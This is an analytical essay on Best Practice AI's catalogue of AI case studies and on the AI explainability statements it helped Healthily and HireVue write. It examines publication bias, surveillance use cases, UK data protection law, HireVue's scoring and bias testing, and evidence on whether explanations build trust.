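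In ZDNet's *ANZ bank unpicking neural networks in effort to avoid dangers*, ANZ's head of retail risk, Jason Humphrey, said he would not put such a model into use until the bank could explain the model's individual decisions, although Australian law did not require this. The library entry includes a shorter version of this point but no later news, and still describes the Nvidia project as "currently a proof of concept". The credit-scoring company FICO reports that ANZ has since used its software to introduce daily scoring, one of Humphrey's aims, for more than 7 million customers.

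### What a collection of case studies can show

A case study can show that somebody has tried a particular use of AI, and sometimes that it worked at least once. This helps managers who don't know what is possible, and may give them a company to call for advice. But they can't tell from case studies how often a use succeeds, because companies and their suppliers have good reasons to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures.

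A library of published cases can greatly overstate how often AI projects succeed. In a hypothetical example, 100 companies try an AI system and 20 succeed. Press releases report 15 of the successes, but only two of the 80 failures become public. A library that collected every published case would hold 17, and 88% of them would be successes, compared with a true success rate of 20%. Adding more press releases would not fix this. Its compilers would need a list of every company that tried the system, drawn up before anyone knew the results.

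The source of a result also matters. The library has a second ASOS entry, about software from a supplier called Celaton. According to the entry's title, ASOS eliminates the risk of inaccurate data in its invoices. No software eliminates that risk, and the summary gives no error rate from before or after ASOS used the software. By contrast, ASOS's own researchers, who had no product to sell, reported costs and drawbacks.

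Stanford researchers Pereira, Graylin and Brynjolfsson (2026) studied 51 company cases over five months for *Enterprise AI Playbook*, looking for the pitfalls that press releases omit. They found that the same technology and use case produced very different outcomes. They attribute the difference to the organisation in every case, rather than to the AI model, a surprisingly uniform finding for 51 complicated projects. If outcomes vary that much within one use case, a success at AXA is fairly weak evidence that the same use will work at another insurer. Fifty-one cases are also too few to give a success rate for any single use.

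In 2019 Gordon reflected on the firm's material in a Medium article, "Smoke and mirrors: what AI case studies tell us about ourselves", which Best Practice AI describes as an analysis of AI bias through real cases. Case studies suit that purpose well, since one well-documented example is enough to show that a system can treat people unfairly. Estimating how often AI benefits companies also requires information about the projects that nobody wrote up.

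### Surveillance and the rationing of public services

The library uses the same format for a police surveillance system as for an invoice reader. Best Practice AI's *Beijing Police identify people by their walking gait* describes software that recognises people by their body shape and walk, even when they hide their faces. The summary presents the software's longer range, compared with facial recognition, as a benefit. The entry gives technical limits, including that the software took about ten minutes to search an hour of video. Its only mention of ethics is a clause quoted from the Associated Press about concern over how far such surveillance will go.

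The 50-metre range comes from the chief executive of Watrix, which sells the software. The entry gives no error rate. ITPro's *Chinese cities roll out gait-recognition technology, alarming human rights campaigners* reported a claimed accuracy of 94%. If that meant wrongly matching 6% of passers-by, a search for one suspect among 10,000 people would flag about 600 innocent people.

A use case on public services is more troubling because it is a general suggestion rather than a report about one police force. According to Best Practice AI's *Allocate access to public goods such as healthcare for individuals*, governments might use algorithms to share out services fairly and efficiently, or for political goals ("minimise dissent and reward behaviour"). Its only benefit tag is for cost savings from better resource allocation. A 2024 copy of the page linked to three case studies: a Swiss trial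 that matched immigrants to regions, an MIT model meant to reduce deaths on liver transplant lists, and China's social credit system. The entry does not mention that these have very different moral stakes.

Best Practice AI promises on the library's front page to help leaders invest in "AI that actually works", so readers may reasonably take an entry as a suggestion. The firm could fairly answer that a catalogue describes what people do with AI and need not approve of it. Leaving out gait recognition would make the library less honest. Some entries carry cautions, and *Optimise public policy decisions* warns that defence and security work in this area is often opaque. The EU AI Act bans some forms of social scoring and treats AI that decides who gets essential public services as high-risk. Best Practice AI already has a risk classification in its governance playbook, and it could show each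 use case's classification beside its benefit tags.

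## The explainability statements for Healthily and HireVue

Explainability is one of the five subjects in the firm's governance playbook, and the one on which outsiders can read its finished work. The firm helped Healthily and HireVue write statements that explain how each company's AI works, why the company uses it, what data went into it and who oversees it.

### Healthily's symptom checker

Healthily's app asks people about their symptoms, then suggests possible causes and what to do next. Andre Ribeiro, the company's chief technology officer, described how it works in a conference talk, *From Symptom Checkers to Smart Chatbots*. The app first checks for danger signs. If a user reports chest pain, it asks about recent injury, because a "no" rules out at least one dangerous condition.

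It then uses Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities as evidence comes in. In an invented example, a sinus infection and flu look equally likely, and facial pain affects 70% of people with a sinus infection and 10% of people with flu. If the user has facial pain, the probability of a sinus infection rises from 50% to about 88%. If not, it falls to 25%. In each round, the software picks the questions that should leave the least uncertainty. Healthily's medical team decided that it may stop once it reaches 90% confidence and has completed at least 12 rounds.

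Few users will want the mathematics, but they may well want to know that doctors chose the stopping point, or that the advice assumes a generally healthy person with no chronic or rare illness. The standard warning in Healthily's *Regulatory Requirements* includes this limit.

Guidance on explaining AI decisions was fairly new when Healthily adopted it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, wrote *Explaining decisions made with AI* with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. They published a draft in December 2019 and the final version in May 2020, according to Slaughter and May's *Explaining AI*. The guidance is advice on good practice, not a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Part 1 The basics of explaining AI*.

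Healthily worked on its statement with Best Practice AI, the law firm Simmons & Simmons and Jacob Turner, a barrister who has written a book on regulating AI. According to Global Legal Post's *Simmons & Simmons and Fountain Court advise on 'world first' AI explainability statement*, they submitted it to the ICO for review and comments. Healthily published the statement in September 2021. It is a set of questions and answers about why the company uses AI and how it built, tests and updates the system.

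### What "reviewed by the ICO" means

Healthily (2021) announced this as the world's first AI explainability statement "reviewed by the ICO". The regulator described its role more carefully. A spokesperson said that Healthily had received feedback, that the published version "reflects that input", and that the statement was the first to have had "consideration from a regulator". The ICO welcomed its publication as an example of how to apply the guidance in practice.

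The ICO read the document, commented on it and liked the idea. It did not say that it had approved the statement, tested the symptom checker or found that Healthily complied with the law. Its feedback is still useful, and few companies can quote a regulator on AI explainability. Simmons & Simmons' *Simmons advises on world's first AI Explainability Statement* repeats the ICO's wording in full.

HireVue (2022), the company's announcement, also describes its statement as reviewed by the ICO, but includes no comment from the regulator. It is unclear what the ICO looked at or whether HireVue changed anything as a result.

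Best Practice AI's ethics page also has an entry headed "Government Recognition", which says that GOV.UK features the firm's work, "recognized as best practice for AI explainability". GOV.UK does feature the work, in a case study that the firm supplied about the Healthily project, *Developing an explainability statement for an AI-enabled medical symptom checker*. The case study is in a collection run by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT).

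DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* states that including a case study is not a government endorsement "of the technique or the organisation", and that the aim is to show the range of options. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), the government unit that launched the collection, gave the same warning in *From principles to practice* (2023) and invited organisations to send in their own cases. A GOV.UK index page, *Document type*, gives a count of 75 case studies. "Featured" is therefore accurate, but "recognized as best practice" is the firm's own interpretation.

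### The data protection rules

The statements are meant to help companies comply with four articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a version of which the UK kept after leaving the EU. Articles 13 and 14 cover what an organisation must tell people when it collects their data, either from them or from someone else. Article 15 lets people ask what data it holds about them and how it uses that data. When software alone makes a decision with serious consequences, these three articles require organisations to give meaningful information about the logic involved.

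Article 22 barred an organisation from making a decision about a person by automated means alone if it had legal or similarly significant effects, unless the decision was necessary for a contract, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented.

The UK has since loosened that rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took full effect on 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox notes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new articles do not apply to earlier decisions. An organisation may now make most such decisions automatically if it gives people information about the decisions it has taken about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO describing the change as a move to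 "a right of challenge with safeguards".

Explanation arguably matters more under the new rules, since people can hardly challenge a decision they don't understand. A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations* lists three occasions for informing people: when an organisation collects their data, when they ask for it and when the organisation makes an automated decision about them. A general statement on a website suits the first occasion well, but it isn't enough for the last, when a rejected applicant needs to know about her own rejection.

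The ICO makes much the same distinction in *What goes into an explanation?*, between process-based explanations, which show that an organisation designed and ran its system responsibly, and outcome-based explanations, which give the reasoning behind a particular result. Explainability statements mostly provide the first kind. European law may require more of the second, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people are entitled to a genuine explanation of both the logic and the results of automated decisions, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*.

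Healthily faces a further difficulty because it handles health data, for which the UK kept stricter rules. A company can let software alone make a significant decision from such data only with explicit consent, or where a contract or the law requires the decision and there is also a substantial public interest. Whether the app makes "decisions" is debatable, since users are free to ignore its advice and see a doctor. But Ribeiro describes partnerships in which the app sends people straight to services that their health insurer provides. If an insurer refused to pay for care because of the app's result, it would be much harder to call that result mere advice.

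### HireVue and the scoring of job applicants

HireVue's reputation was already damaged when it produced its statement. Its customers are employers, who ask applicants to record video answers to set questions. Software then scores the answers. The company also used to analyse applicants' facial expressions, and in 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, complained about its practices to the US Federal Trade Commission. HireVue dropped the facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. The company said its research had found that visual analysis no longer added much to the analysis of applicants' words.

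HireVue's first explainability statement followed in early 2022. In *Hirevue's AI Explainability Statement, An HR industry first*, the company's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga (2022), wrote that describing the technology in detail helped to clear up false assumptions about it. HireVue (2024) called the release of so much proprietary information a significant departure for its industry, but did not mention the facial analysis when making this point. The company published a full new edition in 2025 and a short one, *Explainability Statement* (HireVue, 2026), in January 2026.

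HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* (2025), which again names Best Practice AI among those who prepared it, describes in detail how the company scores applicants' answers. The company says it scores only an applicant's words and ignores face, body language, surroundings and tone of voice. Another company's software first turns the speech into text. A language model then converts each answer into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, and a final model turns those numbers into a score. Each of 19 competencies, such as adaptability and willingness to learn, has its own model.

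HireVue's scoring models learned to predict the marks that about 60 trained raters gave to recorded answers. Two or three raters marked each answer on a five-level scale from "novice" to "expert". The average correlation between the models' scores and the human ratings is 0.69, where 1 would be perfect agreement. HireVue says this equals or beats published results for similar systems. At that level, the scores and ratings share slightly less than half of their variation, so many applicants must get a score noticeably different from the one a trained rater would have given. Agreement with raters is also not evidence that the people who score well go on to do the job well.

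Under the heading "How do we test for and avoid or mitigate bias?", HireVue explains that it compares pass rates between groups before an employer uses a model. One of its tests is the American four-fifths rule. If 50% of men and 36% of women passed, the women's rate would be 72% of the men's, which is below four-fifths and could count as evidence of discrimination. HireVue would then look for the inputs that were closely tied to sex but did little to measure the competency, and adjust them.

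This answer is clear, but details elsewhere in the document show its limits. Once a model is in use, HireVue can repeat the check only if the employer supplies data on applicants' sex, age and ethnicity. In its latest rating study, three-quarters of the sample came from North America and 9% from Europe, which a British employer might want to ask about. HireVue reports that the transcription software gets 7% to 10% of words wrong across four ethnic groups. For people who speak English with a foreign accent, it says only that the software did better than its competitors.

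Under another heading, "What happens when we spot a potential issue?", HireVue explains that directors can approve a pause in scoring and that the company then tells the affected customers. It keeps the raw data so it can rescore interviews, but won't change a score without first speaking to the employer. An applicant can learn from this that mistakes can be corrected, but that HireVue will deal with the employer about them.

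Applicants can refuse AI scoring, in which case a recruiter marks their answers on the same scale. They may also get a feedback report on their performance, which is the closest thing here to an outcome-based explanation. HireVue says in one passage that candidates receive this report, but elsewhere lists it as a setting that employers can switch off. HireVue recommends leaving it on.

### Who makes the hiring decision

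HireVue says the final decision "always remains with the employer". Under the GDPR, the employer is the controller, which decides how and why to use the data, and HireVue is a processor acting on the employer's instructions. Most of the GDPR's duties therefore fall on the employer, and an applicant has to go to the employer to challenge a rejection.

How employers use the scores is a separate question. The ICO talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for *Recruitment rewired*. Its main finding was that many employers using automated recruitment were probably relying on decisions made by software alone. They also needed to tell candidates more about it. The employers had volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not measure how common the practice is. The report's summary does not single out HireVue's customers.

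A supplier's statement can't fully explain how an employer uses its product. HireVue's *AI readiness guide* confirms that employers set the score thresholds and pass/fail criteria. Suppose an employer gets 2,000 applications and rejects everyone in the bottom tier without watching any videos. The employer is legally responsible for those rejections, but no person has meaningfully decided any of them. HireVue's description of its product could be accurate and still mislead applicants about what happened to them, so the employer needs to publish an explanation as well.

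### What writing a statement can expose

Greenman (2022) makes a commercial and legal case for these statements in *Five reasons why your AI needs an Explainability Statement*. Customers like to know that the information exists, even if they never read it. Courts in the Netherlands and Italy had already ruled on how companies such as Uber, Ola and Deliveroo used algorithms to manage their workers, and he thought a statement might offer some legal protection. But an opponent could quote an inaccurate statement against the company.

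His more interesting argument is that writing a public document forces people inside the company to discuss the AI system together. Those who build it, supply the data, worry about the regulations and answer to customers may never have done so, and "you would be surprised what might have slipped between the cracks". A company that tries to answer "Who is responsible for monitoring?" will soon find out if nobody is. According to Best Practice AI's GOV.UK case study, clients have to document their governance and risk management, and the outside team flags gaps for later improvement.

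This is plausible, but neither Greenman's article nor the case study includes an example of a gap that the work uncovered. The closest example comes from an audit of HireVue's procedures. The auditors judged that HireVue exceeded the standard in eight of ten areas and met it in the other two. They recommended, among other things, that HireVue keep better records of customers' approval of the models, and HireVue says it has since introduced document trails for this. Writing a statement might reveal the same sort of weakness, but in this case the auditors found it.

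The main limitation of a statement, as Best Practice AI acknowledges in the case study, is that it can propose improvements but "cannot make them happen". The firm also expects clients to have paid for other checks beforehand, such as an audit for bias. Healthily, for instance, commissioned a separate review of its quality management with an emphasis on clinical safety, which PRSB's *Apps review* describes. People can learn from a statement that tests took place and perhaps how they went, but the statement isn't itself a test.

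A second limitation is that the company chooses the questions. If it has no good answer about monitoring, it can leave that question out, and few readers would notice. A fixed list of questions would make omissions visible.

### Whether explanations help

Greenman presents the statements as a way to keep public trust. In *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Symptom Checker* (2021), Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues tested whether explanations have that effect in apps like Healthily's. They showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that is much less familiar than migraine. The diagnosis came with one of several types of explanation, or with none.

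For migraine, the type of explanation made no significant difference to trust. For temporal arteritis there was a hint of a difference, but it wasn't statistically significant by the usual standard. The researchers concluded that explanations do little for people who already know about a disease, and that apps should tailor them to what each user needs to know. A single document for all readers can't do that. The experiment used short explanations of one diagnosis, so it tests the statements only indirectly. But if a sentence shown beside the diagnosis barely changes people's trust, a long document on a legal page seems unlikely to do much better.

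More trust isn't always a good result, either, because an explanation that persuades someone to follow bad advice does harm. A better test would measure whether people who had read a statement were more likely to spot a wrong recommendation, or to seek help when they had a problem the app couldn't handle.

The UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), discussed these problems at a simulation workshop in March 2025. Its report, *Insights from the AI Airlock Simulation Workshops*, records the views of people from regulators, the health service, industry and universities, and is not formal policy. Participants thought current explainability statements often lacked detail about how users would interpret the information. They also warned that too much explanation can overwhelm people and reduce their confidence, while too little can lead to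 blind trust.

Their solution was to give different readers different versions, with more detail for regulators than for patients. HireVue seems to have moved in this direction. Its full statement mentions "Cohen's d" and "Fisher's Exact", which most job applicants won't understand, so the short edition presumably suits them better. Workshop participants named Healthily's statement as a useful example and suggested that a standard template, perhaps endorsed by the MHRA, would make statements easier to compare. This is the best independent support on record for the firm's work, though it is a favourable mention in a discussion and doesn't show that patients were better off.

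The benefit to regulators is clearer. An inspector can learn from a good statement which models a company uses, which tests it says it ran and which team to call, and this saves time at the start of an inquiry. But the ICO learned about automated rejections by talking to employers, and it could not have learned from any supplier's statement how those employers were using the scores.

### Who else has published one

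When HireVue's statement came out in March 2022, Greenman said that more and more organisations were preparing their own. The same announcement described Best Practice AI and its partners as the world's leading publishers of such statements, but the firm names only two clients on its ethics page, Healthily and HireVue.

Others have since produced similar documents. The developers of OncoFlow, a system that suggests cancer treatments, wrote an explainability statement, which participants discussed at the MHRA's workshop. Healthdirect Australia, a public health information service, explains the AI behind its helpline and symptom checker in *Quality and safety of Healthdirect's triage service statement*. One of its services, Pregnancy, Birth and Baby, publishes a broader transparency statement, *How we use AI*. Nothing suggests that the Australian documents derive from Healthily's, and public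 bodies have their own reasons to publish them.

Explainability statements have spread somewhat, mainly in healthcare, but they are not routine. British law could change that. The ICO is reviewing the guidance that Healthily followed and plans a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to its draft guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (March 2026). If the code calls for something like an explainability statement, companies will have a much stronger reason to write one than the hope of being trusted.
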